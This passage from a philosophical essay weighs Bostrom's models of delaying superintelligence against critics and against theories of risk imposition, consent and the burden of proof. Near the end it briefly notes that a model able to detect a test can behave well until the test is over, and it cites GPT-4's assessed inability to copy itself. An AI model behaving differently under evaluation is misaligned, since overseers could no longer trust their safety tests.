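People who expect to die soon have the most to lose from waiting. Under Bostrom's formula, again with a catastrophe probability of 20%, someone with a 10% chance of dying in the next year should want a year's delay only if it cuts the catastrophe probability by more than 8 percentage points. For someone with a 0.2% chance of dying, a cut of about 0.1 points is enough. A cancer patient and her healthy daughter could therefore disagree about a pause even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

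According to Bostrom, poor people would also gain more from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. They tend to die younger, too. Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view would justify launching sooner than his main models suggest.

The opposite conclusion follows if a person has had a full life by about seventy, because old people would then gain little from more years, while a failed launch would deprive the young of most of their lives. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their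 lives even when they are ill, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

The argument about the poor also depends on who gets the new medicine, a question Bostrom leaves out of his analysis. A farmer in Malawi would face the full risk of a launch but might wait decades for the medicine, or never get it. If only the very rich got it, average life expectancy would hardly rise, so only a very small risk of extinction would be worth taking.

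### Objections to the models

Häggström objects to counting only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, he writes that Bostrom can disown any reckless conclusion by saying he was only exploring one moral view, but should take responsibility for choosing to publish that analysis first. Another critic, commenting on the online version, pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied to his critics there that he doesn't endorse the view as a whole, but that it may be part of a sensible position. He also argued that governments do far more for current citizens than for people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

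Even a modest concern for the future makes the optimal delay much longer. Another commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the future safer for later generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly safety progress, the optimal delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. The people making this sacrifice could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Under this assumption, an immediate launch was not optimal in any of the cases in Bostrom's table.

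Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that the calculation leaves out ordinary people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom's answer is that parents may want a delay for their children's sake, but children may want to hurry for their parents' sake, so the effects could roughly cancel out. This works for concern about living relatives. It doesn't cover the hope of having grandchildren or leaving something behind, which a catastrophe would destroy and a delay usually would not.

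Häggström doubts that people would accept anything like the risks in the models. He guesses that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. His guess is speculative, but so is the assumption that people would trade years of life at the rate in Bostrom's formulas. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

A more technical objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to represent the share of humanity that a launch would kill. Under the simple formula, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years is about as good as never launching, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. Most people would find that trade monstrous. Yet anyone who cares about humanity's future should prefer it to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because at least some people would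 survive to rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the formula shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to reject the exchange, but also to think that life expectancy can't settle whether a launch is acceptable. Bostrom's more elaborate models still rely mainly on the length and quality of lives. The same commenter noted that with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the model with waiting still leads to a launch at a 32% risk of extinction.

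Other critics think the models leave out the best alternative, which is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does consider this. In one of his cases with a 50% starting risk, the ideal pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate before launch fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old. But he never estimates how likely such a drop is, though he gives detailed schedules for safety research. In the comments he agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people's bodies for later revival, would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks progress on ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

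The models also treat death as the worst outcome. One commenter worried about a future in which a few powerful people control a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. If some outcomes are worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower than any of the models imply, though nobody has a good way to estimate how much lower.

### How a pause could go wrong

Even people who are sure that a delay would help may not get the delay they want. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have helped. Clumsy regulation could hold up useful products while doing nothing about the real danger. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects. If campaigners predict a catastrophe and it doesn't come, people may ignore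 the next warning.

Some of the dangers would come from a successful pause. Governments might build a powerful surveillance system to enforce it. Chips and training methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends and society has no time to adapt. A recession could make countries more hostile to one another. A temporary pause might also become permanent, which would deny existing people the benefits altogether.

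One commenter answered that many of Bostrom's 14 dangers describe a failed pause, and that a good treaty would also restrict chips and training methods. The draft treaties do include such restrictions. But governments that attempt a pause can't be sure it will succeed, so the chance of failure counts against attempting one. Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of the dangers is, and he mentions that an unsuccessful campaign could still do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research.

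The dangers also depend on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with the leading company using up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up, but it may last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also outlive its purpose or exempt the military. An international ban could close those loopholes, but it would need stronger enforcement and carry a greater risk of never ending. He also sees a place for more limited measures, such as an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

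Because of these complications, Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Kulveit expects people to overlook that sentence and remember his surgery analogy.

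## When it is permissible to expose others to risk

A surgeon needs the patient's permission as well as good odds before she operates. Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and heart surgery leaves out that permission. Showing that a gamble would lengthen people's lives on average doesn't settle whether anyone may take it on their behalf. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly using examples such as cars, factories and vaccines.

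Almost everything people do puts somebody else at risk. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, writing in the 1980s, gave the example of lighting a gas stove to make coffee, which carries a tiny chance of an explosion that kills the neighbour. If everyone had an absolute right not to be put at risk, nobody could make coffee or drive to work. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), in *The paralysis argument*, extend this problem to distant effects. A trip to the shops slightly changes the traffic, and over decades that can change who meets, who has children and who dies in accidents. They argue that the usual moral rules against doing harm would therefore require people to do as little as possible, a conclusion they call absurd.

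The obvious alternative is to accept an activity if its expected benefits, summed over everybody, exceed its expected harms. Risk analysts often measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity, as *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains. Suppose a new factory would save ten million shoppers $2 each on detergent, but its fumes would kill one of the neighbours. If a life is worth $10 million, the factory is acceptable because its benefits exceed its harms by $10 million. Many people find that outrageous, because no shopper gains anything that compares with a life. Adding up benefits and harms this way also leaves no moral difference between taking a risk yourself for some gain and exposing somebody else to it for the same gain, as the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out.

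### Chosen and unchosen risks

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to find out which risks society already tolerates. He compared the death rates of activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity with their benefits, and estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when they don't. He inferred these preferences from statistics on what people do. Otway and Cohen (1975) noted in *Revealed Preferences*, their comments on his work, that the other way to learn people's preferences is to survey them.

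There is good reason to treat chosen and unchosen risks differently. A climber can judge whether the view is worth the danger and go home if the weather turns, while someone who lives beside a chemical plant may have no such control. But it isn't right to impose a risk just because people have put up with it. Workers breathed asbestos for decades because they didn't know what it did to them, and some who knew couldn't afford to quit. The line between chosen and unchosen risks isn't sharp either, since a man who drives to the only job in the area has only partly chosen the risk of driving. Starr's figure is therefore some evidence that people care about choice, but it can't serve as a limit on the risk others may impose on them.

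### Compensation and prohibition

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Nozick (1974) compares each person's rights to a border that others may cross with consent. He asks why society shouldn't also let people cross it without consent, as long as they pay full compensation, which is enough to leave the victim no worse off than if they hadn't crossed.

One of his answers is that people would live in fear, even if they knew they would be compensated. Suppose a stranger tells a man that he may break his arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if he does. The man would spend the month afraid, even if he thinks $2,000 is a fair price for a broken arm. If only the people who get hurt are paid, everyone else's fear goes uncompensated. Another answer is that bare compensation gives the victim no share of the gains. If you would pay $1,000 to cross my land and I would accept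 $100, a bargain would normally give me some of the $900 difference, but paying me $100 in compensation would let you keep all of it. There are also some injuries for which no amount of money could fully compensate the victim.

Yet Nozick doesn't want to forbid every boundary crossing without prior consent, because often nobody can know in advance who the victims will be. For a risky activity, society might pay only the people who get hurt, or everyone exposed to the danger. He thinks paying everyone is fairer, but expects it to be enormously expensive to administer.

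He also admits that he can't tell how small a risk must be before it stops violating anyone's rights. A threshold of expected harm doesn't fit a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected cost of one penny, so a threshold set there would forbid much of ordinary life. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines thresholds and duties of compensation as ways to avoid this paralysis, and finds problems with both. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, thinks the mistake is to consider only the person in danger. The people whose conduct creates the risk have rights too, and a ban would restrict what they can do, so a theory has to balance the rights of both.

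Nozick similarly argues that people may forbid some risky activities but should compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, but nobody can know that beforehand, so other people may stop him from driving. Because that is a serious disadvantage in a society built around cars, those who gain the extra safety should compensate him, for example by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to a man who wants to play Russian roulette on them. They also owe nothing to a manufacturer for banning his most profitable process if it is dangerous and he has other ways to make money. Compensation is due only to people disadvantaged compared with the normal situation, and it covers only that disadvantage, not everything they might have gained.

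This principle depends on how one describes the activity. Nearly everyone has fun and earns a living, and those descriptions also cover playing Russian roulette and running a dangerous factory. Nozick concedes that he has no complete answer. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls his treatment of risky acts radically mistaken, and Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the larger argument it belongs to fails at every step. But the example of the epileptic driver doesn't depend on the rest of the theory. People can be right to forbid something and still owe help to a person who bears far more than his share of the burden.

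### Fair exchanges of risk

Drivers endanger one another without paying compensation, and few people think this is unjust. The legal scholar Charles Fried, whose view Nozick discusses, suggested that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death because each gets the same freedom in return.

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, turns this idea into a general rule. Everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something outweighs it. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. People in such a system may impose different kinds of risk on each other. A farmer's pesticides may endanger a shopkeeper whose delivery vans endanger the farmer, and both may be better off than if neither could work. The detergent factory fails this test unless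 its neighbours themselves gain enough, however much the shoppers save.

Some people never receive their side of the exchange. Nozick mentions children who die in accidents before they are old enough to drive, and the same is true of adults who take no part in an activity. The rule also needs a baseline. Compared with having no roads, even a badly run road system probably benefits almost everyone, so it would pass even if cheap safety barriers could prevent half the deaths. A more demanding version would compare the system with the safest arrangement that still delivers most of the benefits.

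### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, treats an act as wrong if every principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle only because of how it would affect people in their own position. Nobody can add up different people's complaints, so a million headaches never outweigh one death. This explains what is wrong with the detergent factory, but it leaves open whether a person's complaint is about the chance of harm or the harm itself.

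*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Johann Frick's vaccine cases, from a 2015 article. A virus will kill one million children unless they receive a vaccine, and there are three to choose from.

| Vaccine | What happens | Expected deaths | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 0 | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
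| 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1% chance that it fails | 1,000 | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | It fails for 1,000 children whose names are known | 1,000 | Certain death | Death |

On the *ex ante* view, we should judge a choice by each person's prospects beforehand, so vaccine 2 is better than vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 is better than vaccine 3. On the *ex post* view, we should judge it by how people will fare in the end. Vaccine 2 will almost certainly fail for some of the million children, and their complaint will then be as strong as that of the children vaccine 3 is sure to fail. Vaccine 1 is therefore best on this view.

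Frick defends the ex ante view by considering one child at a time. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to a girl called Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, while vaccine 2 gives her an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Even the parents of a child who dies would have to admit that the doctors made the best choice for her at the time.

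The argument is persuasive when vaccine 2 has a 0.1% chance of failure, but on the same numbers it would remain the better choice until that chance reached 20%. At 19%, about 190,000 children would die so that the rest could avoid a paralysed leg. Few parents would accept that risk, so 8 is probably too low a value for life with a paralysed leg. The amount of risk the ex ante view permits therefore depends heavily on how one scores the outcomes.

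Rüger has a deeper objection to the ex ante view. Suppose a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You can let him shoot at one box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving those people with permanent but fairly minor scars. If you can see that Zeta is in the fatal box, contractualists will tell you to save her, since death is far worse than a scar. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the fatal box. If the scars lower the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each person's expected value is 9.62 if you let one die and 9.52 if you don't. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let one person die to spare the others their scars.

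With these values, the answer switches once more than 20 others would be scarred. The number of people on each side decides the matter, even though no individual's injury gets worse as the numbers grow. Contractualism was meant to avoid this kind of adding up. Frick accepts that his view counts numbers in this way, but it seems odd that painting over the glass should make it right to let Zeta die.

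The ex ante view can also leave out how many people would benefit when that number should matter. In another of Frick's cases, a mining company can either rescue Jones, a trapped miner, or spend the money on safety work that would cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Jones has the strongest claim because he faces certain death. With 1,000 other miners, the work would save 20 lives on average, and Jones's claim would still be the strongest. Frick thinks that at some number the company should let Jones die, and he allows principles from outside contractualism to decide such cases.

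The ex post view has the opposite fault, which is that it seems to forbid too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm to a piece of falling aeroplane. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. About ten of them will get hurt, and no passenger would lose anything as important as an arm if air travel stopped. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualist principles which really do refuse to add up harms would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risks. (This is Barbara Fried, not Charles.)

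Endörfer thinks compensation solves much of the problem. If $500,000 would make up for Jeb's injury, airlines can fly as long as they pay him that amount. The ex ante view can't explain why they should pay him in particular. They could instead give all ten million people 50 cents each in advance, which would cost the same, $5 million, and be worth as much to each person beforehand. They would then owe Jeb nothing more when he lost his arm, which Endörfer calls callous.

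But money can't compensate the dead. If falling parts killed people instead of injuring them, Endörfer accepts that the ex post view would probably forbid flights over houses, unless a ban would do someone comparable harm. Ambulances may still speed through traffic if that saves more lives than it takes. He thinks a moral theory can reasonably demand this much caution. Many people would disagree, since most building projects and all but the lowest speed limits can be expected to kill someone eventually.

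### Whether a risk wrongs someone who is never hurt

These theories mostly address when a risk is acceptable. A further question is whether an unacceptable risk wrongs a person who comes to no harm. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth has plainly behaved badly, but it is less clear that she has wronged Adam.

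John Oberdiek, whose book *Imposing risk* (2017) defends a right against being put at risk, thinks she has. If someone lays traps in a wood, a walker has fewer safe paths, even if he doesn't know about the traps and never steps on one. On Oberdiek's view, risk reduces a person's autonomy in the same way, by closing off safe options. A reviewer of his earlier work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objects that this is little more than a metaphor. A trap is physically in the walker's way, but Adam could walk wherever he liked while Beth was driving. Rowe also doubts that a mere risk interferes with a person enough to count as a harm.

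Thomson came to doubt that people have a right against risk in addition to their right against harm. This view avoids paralysis, because using the stove violates no right unless it explodes. But it also means that Beth violates Adam's rights only if she hits him, which is largely a matter of luck. One can still condemn her as reckless. The most defensible position is probably that Beth wrongs Adam without harming him, much as a burglar who tries a locked door and walks away wrongs the owner.

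If imposing a risk can wrong someone, people need to know how large the risk is, but its size depends on how it is described. The same night drive can be described as a trip on an empty road, which carries little danger, or as a trip on a road that a child in dark clothes is crossing, which is extremely dangerous. According to another review in Jotwell, Oberdiek's solution is that people must describe the risks they impose in a way they could justify to others on the available evidence. Sincere confidence is therefore no excuse if the evidence doesn't support it. This matters most for new technologies because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, exact odds are rare outside games of dice and coins.

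### When the harm would strike everyone

In nearly all of these examples, some people suffer and others survive to enjoy the benefits, unlike in a disaster that kills everyone. A fourth vaccine might have a 99.9% chance of saving all one million children and a 0.1% chance of saving none. Each child's prospects are the same as with vaccine 2, and the expected number of deaths is still 1,000. But with vaccine 2 some children will almost certainly die, while with the fourth vaccine very likely none will.

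The ex ante view treats the two vaccines alike. The ex post view probably doesn't, although Endörfer doesn't discuss such a case. He lets contractualists discount a harm by its improbability unless it is close to certain that somebody will suffer it. Since the fourth vaccine has only a 0.1% chance of killing anyone, a child's complaint against it is a thousandth as strong as a complaint against death, just as it is on the ex ante view. The two views therefore give the same result when a harm would strike either everybody or nobody.

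The ex post view is more lenient when the deaths would all happen together. It would forbid a vaccine that is sure to kill about a thousand of a million children, but allow one that might kill all million. Anyone who thinks losing a whole population is worse than the same number of expected deaths scattered among survivors will find this backwards. Judging the practice instead of the single act partly solves the problem. If a society runs a 1% risk of extinction every year, the chance that it dies out reaches 63% after 100 years and 95% after 300, so it becomes foreseeable that somebody will die in a catastrophe.

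Refusing to add up complaints leads to stranger results. Suppose an experiment would save a dying man but has a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth. His chance of survival would rise from zero to 99%, while everyone else's would fall by one percentage point. He has by far the strongest individual claim, as Jones does in the mine case, even though the experiment would cause 82 million deaths on average. The ex post view doesn't obviously help, because it may discount deaths in an unlikely catastrophe but not the man's death, which is certain without the experiment. To forbid the experiment, a contractualist has to let the number of people affected count, as Frick does in the mine case, or hold that endangering people is much worse than failing to save someone.

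*If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues for a related conclusion about charity, that contractualism supports helping the global poor more than funding projects against existential risk. (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets.) But a donor who buys nets has not created the existential risk, and people who create a risk bear more responsibility for it than people who fail to reduce it.

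Adding up costs and benefits avoids the absurd result about the dying man, because it counts all 82 million expected deaths. But it would still permit exposing everyone to a risk whenever the total gain was large enough, even if none of them agreed. The ex ante view permits such a risk most clearly when taking it gives each person better prospects than any available alternative, including waiting until the risk is smaller. The ex post view can permit the risk if taking it prevents a comparable and more likely disaster, for the same reason that it allows ambulances to speed. Taking a 1% risk of extinction to remove a 3% risk could pass that test, but taking it to make people richer would be much harder to defend.

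Theories that require compensation are stricter, since extinction would leave nobody to compensate. For ordinary deaths, Nozick suggests that a person could sell a company the right to collect compensation if a risky activity kills him, and so benefit while he is alive. This would not work for extinction, because no company would survive to collect. The remaining option is to pay everyone in advance for being exposed to the risk. If people accepted an average of $1,000 for a 0.1% chance of death, a tenth of what the usual American value of a statistical life implies, paying all 8.2 billion people would cost $8.2 trillion.

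Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, looks for a principle that would stop catastrophic risks without stopping desirable progress. She proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what people could realistically repair. Extinction is the clearest case of such harm, so the principle would forbid risking it. But the principle would need a minimum probability below which it doesn't apply, to avoid blocking almost all new experiments, since one can imagine a tiny chance that almost any of them ends in disaster.

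Hansson's rule is hard to apply to universal risks because so few people can create them. Drivers can accept danger from one another because all of them drive. Someone who exposes the world to a risk of extinction takes a liberty that almost nobody else could take, and if many people did take it, the risks would add up. Ten projects that each carried an independent 1% risk would together carry a risk of nearly 10%. To satisfy the rule, such a project would have to benefit each person it endangers and share the benefits fairly, not just benefit people on average.

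People who run such a project would die with everyone else if it failed, which removes the familiar complaint that the powerful endanger others while keeping themselves safe. It also suggests that they sincerely think the gamble is worthwhile. But being on the bus himself, even with his own children, doesn't entitle a drunk driver to endanger his passengers. He may also have more to gain from arriving early than they do.

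### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

Consent would avoid most of these difficulties. A patient gives *actual consent* when she signs a form before an operation. Her consent counts only if she understands the main dangers and could have refused. It covers only what she agreed to, so a surgeon who has her consent to operate on her knee may not also take out her appendix.

Researchers can consent to dangers that only they will face. *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), a record of U.S. House of Representatives hearings on gene-splicing experiments, includes a statement that separates those dangers from dangers to the public and says that "Those at risk must be involved in making the choice." Individual consent is impossible for a risk to everyone on Earth. Young children can't give it, and requiring everyone else's consent would let any one person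 veto the project. Voting is more practical, but people who vote against a risk haven't consented to it. If a vote can bind them, it must be for some other reason, such as the fairness of the procedure.

*Tacit consent* is agreement that people show by what they do, as when a customer agrees to pay for a meal by ordering it. Governments and companies often find it convenient because they can read it into almost any behaviour. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that a man who stays on a ship hasn't agreed to obey its captain if he was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Silence or staying put counts as consent only when a person knows it will be taken that way and has a reasonable way to refuse.

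*Imposed Risk Controversies*, an article in the Cato Journal, raises two objections to the argument that people accept a risk when they move to a place where they might have foreseen that a dangerous activity would later begin. The danger may have been hard to foresee, even if it looks obvious in hindsight. The argument would also invite extortion, since anyone could announce a dangerous project and then demand payment for giving it up. A person who buys a cheap house next to an existing airport is in a weaker position, because the price already reflects the noise.

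*Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to if they were asked under fair conditions. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient, and Frick's argument about Ann works in much the same way. Hypothetical consent is most convincing when the person can't answer, the need is urgent and nearly everyone would want the same thing. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract. Even if your neighbour would have sold you his car for $5,000, you can't leave the money on his doorstep and take the car. Hypothetical consent may show that a risk is reasonable, but it doesn't give anyone permission to impose that risk on people who could speak for themselves.

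The popularity of chatbots is weak evidence that their users tacitly consent to AI's risks. A subscriber agrees to pay the fee and perhaps to put up with some bad advice, but she hasn't agreed to whatever the company builds next with her money, just as someone who buys a kettle hasn't agreed to live beside the manufacturer's new power station. Many users also know little about the dangers of more capable models, so we can't infer from their use of chatbots whether they would accept those dangers.

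Canceling her subscription wouldn't protect her either. She would lose a useful tool and face almost exactly the same risk as before, so even someone terrified of the next model has good reason to keep using this one. Some of the parents surveyed by Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues were in a similar position, since they let their own children use AI but would have preferred a ban for all students.

People's use of AI is weak evidence that they accept the risk. If someone understands the danger, knows that her fees help pay for new models and still recommends the product to her friends, she probably doesn't object very strongly. But she can accept the risk only for herself, and a catastrophe would also kill people who have never used a chatbot.

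## Comparing the developers' risk with the cost of a pause, and who may decide

A government that pauses AI development doesn't get everyone's consent either. Suppose a woman with cancer has a 10% chance of dying in the next year, and there is a 10% chance that continued AI development would produce a treatment in time to save her. A one-year pause then lowers her chance of survival by one percentage point. Continued development lowers it by about the same amount if it carries a 1% chance of killing everybody, and she hasn't agreed to either risk.

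Supporters of a pause object that a few companies are gambling with the lives of people who never consented. The symmetry argument against a pause is that it would also gamble with lives, above all those of old and sick people whom faster progress might have saved. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues for taking a slowdown seriously, but she admits that for people now alive a delay "could mean dying as our ancestors did". If lack of consent counts equally against both sides, the choice between them depends only on which danger is greater.

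Pausing AI and developing it are equally dangerous only for some people, since a pause endangers the patient's healthy daughter far less than development does. The two ways of endangering someone may also differ morally, even when the risks are equal.

### Whether the two impositions differ

Most people think it is worse to push a man into a river than to fail to pull him out. On this view, developers whose AI killed people would have caused those deaths, while a pause would only allow deaths from disease. That is a fair description of a company that pauses its own work, since it owes nobody a superintelligence and is withholding its own help.

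A ban is different from failing to help because it stops other people from helping. Someone who holds back a swimmer about to rescue a drowning man has done more than let him drown. Similarly, a ban puts the state between a company that wants to develop a drug and a patient who wants to buy it. Critics of a pause are right that this is an act in itself and needs a justification.

But it matters how the rescue would work. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver who is hurrying to save five people from the tide and finds a man trapped on the only road. She thought the driver must not run over the man, even though the five will die. If she was right, a police officer who stops the driver does not wrong the five. Similarly, a patient may have a claim to other people's help, but not to help that they can provide only by endangering everyone else.

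In Foot's case the trapped man is certain to die. If the driver had only a one-in-a-million chance of hitting somebody, the officer should let him through. So the difference between causing harm and withholding help makes a risk harder to justify, but the size of the risk still matters.

People also tend to have a stronger claim to keep what they have than to get something new. A pause that switched off the software in a radiology department would be harder to defend than one that delayed a drug nobody has invented. The same principle applies to the risks developers impose, since everyone already has a life to lose. Bostrom objects that nobody starts out safe, because people face disease, war and engineered pandemics whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. He is right, so launching superintelligence could reduce a person's total danger. But unless it does, the existing dangers don't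 excuse adding a new one.

Supporters of a pause often point out that a mistaken pause, unlike extinction, is reversible. This is a good reason for humanity as a whole to prefer waiting, but a much weaker one for the woman with cancer. If she dies in the second year of a pause, she gains nothing when it ends in the third.

A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Even without procrastination, the people in charge might never be very old or very sick, so each new group of leaders would have its own reasons to wait another few decades. Grace doubts that halted research would never restart. Bostrom agrees that competition would probably prevent endless delay, and worries more about a single international body with broad discretion over timing. One remedy would be a pause that lapses on a fixed date unless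 its supporters win a vote to renew it.

The two sides also differ in who profits. The owners of a successful AI company could become enormously rich, and Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want to hurry. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by someone who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, argues that unless there is a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the gains. Profit alone doesn't make a risk wrong, since surgeons also charge for dangerous operations, but it does give other people a reason to distrust the developers' estimates of the danger. Some people would profit from a pause too, including the shareholders of a company whose lead the pause protected.

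Governments could compensate some of those who lose from a pause. They can't compensate a patient after she dies waiting for a treatment, but before then they could spend more on her care and on medical research that the pause doesn't restrict. By Nozick's reasoning about the epileptic driver, healthy people who want a pause owe the sick compensation. Developers, by contrast, could compensate people for extinction only before it happened.

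A developer's risk is therefore harder to justify than a delay that causes the same number of deaths, mainly because the developer would create a new danger for people who gain little from it. How much harder is a matter of judgement. If AI had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, none of these differences would justify keeping a cure from a dying person.

### Rights, liberty and the burden of proof

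Grace writes that "AI researchers do not have a moral right to endanger the world." She was answering people who worry about AI risk but thought that asking for a slowdown would betray their friends in AI laboratories. She replies that building machines that could plausibly destroy the world better deserves to be called a betrayal. She adds that the matter would be more complicated if researchers were confident that their work was safe, but many of them aren't.

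Her claim is hard to deny, since nobody thinks a chemist has a right to endanger a city because the work is interesting. But it doesn't follow that any particular government or treaty body has the authority to stop researchers, or that everything they do endangers the world. Improving a spam filter, for example, probably endangers nobody.

The opposing view starts from liberty. If a company wants to train a model, investors want to pay for it and customers want to use it, they may go ahead until somebody shows that they are harming others. Defenders of this view often appeal to John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher who argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. But Mill accepted that society could step in before any damage occurred if there was a definite risk of it. So a follower of Mill can agree with Grace that nobody may endanger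 the world, and still doubt that the risk is definite enough to justify a ban when experts disagree widely about its probability.

The two sides therefore disagree mostly about who has to prove what. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the Statement on Superintelligence, puts the burden on developers, since the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the technology was safe. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) also wants developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. He points out that OpenAI did not meet that standard when it released GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's report concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but said that further research was needed to characterise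 such risks fully.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues from evolution that the value of general intelligence is unproven and that people should be careful about building more of it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten their own survival. The crabs are weak evidence about what an AI would do, but his conclusion also relies on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people who might cause grave harm should not treat uncertainty as permission to proceed.

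A burden of proof is a rule for acting when nobody knows the answer, and the right one depends on which mistake is worse. Let *B* be the loss from stopping a project that was safe, *H* the loss from allowing one that was harmful, and *p* the probability that it is harmful. Stopping it costs (1 − *p*) × *B* on average and allowing it costs *p* × *H*, so it is better to stop when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

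If stopping a harmless project is as bad as allowing a harmful one, the project should stop when it is more likely than not to be harmful. If allowing a harmful project is 99 times worse, a 1% probability of harm is enough to justify stopping it. Criminal courts follow similar reasoning. Someone who would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person should convict only when more than 91% sure of guilt.

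So neither side can treat its own burden of proof as neutral. People who emphasise extinction will set a lower threshold of risk for stopping AI than people who emphasise delayed cures. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks a risk of extinction below 2% would not be a good enough reason to halt AI, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks would add up.

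Either burden of proof could also be impossible to meet. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and a model that can detect a test can behave well until the test is over. Developers who had to prove safety beyond doubt might therefore never be able to release a model, and critics who had to prove harm might be able to do so only after it had happened. A sensible compromise is to require more evidence of safety when the possible damage is larger and harder to repair. Governments already require drug companies to test new medicines before selling them, but they don't require publishers to prove that novels are harmless.

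### A surgeon, a taxi driver and a captain

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery is useful for thinking about the odds but a poor guide to consent. A heart patient decides for himself and risks only his own life, while launching a superintelligence would risk everyone's. In the comments on Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis leaves no place for the patient's wishes and gives the decision to a social planner. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can help him do so, whoever ought to decide about AI. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the analogy still suggests permission that nobody has given.

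Häggström instead compares AI developers to a taxi driver approaching a bridge that has started to lift. The driver asks his passenger whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing her, two members of her family and the driver himself. She would refuse, but he at least asked her, unlike the developers. This comparison is one-sided too, since saving five minutes is trivial next to curing cancer. Häggström accepts that AI could do far more good than the driver could, but replies that it also puts billions of lives at stake instead of four.

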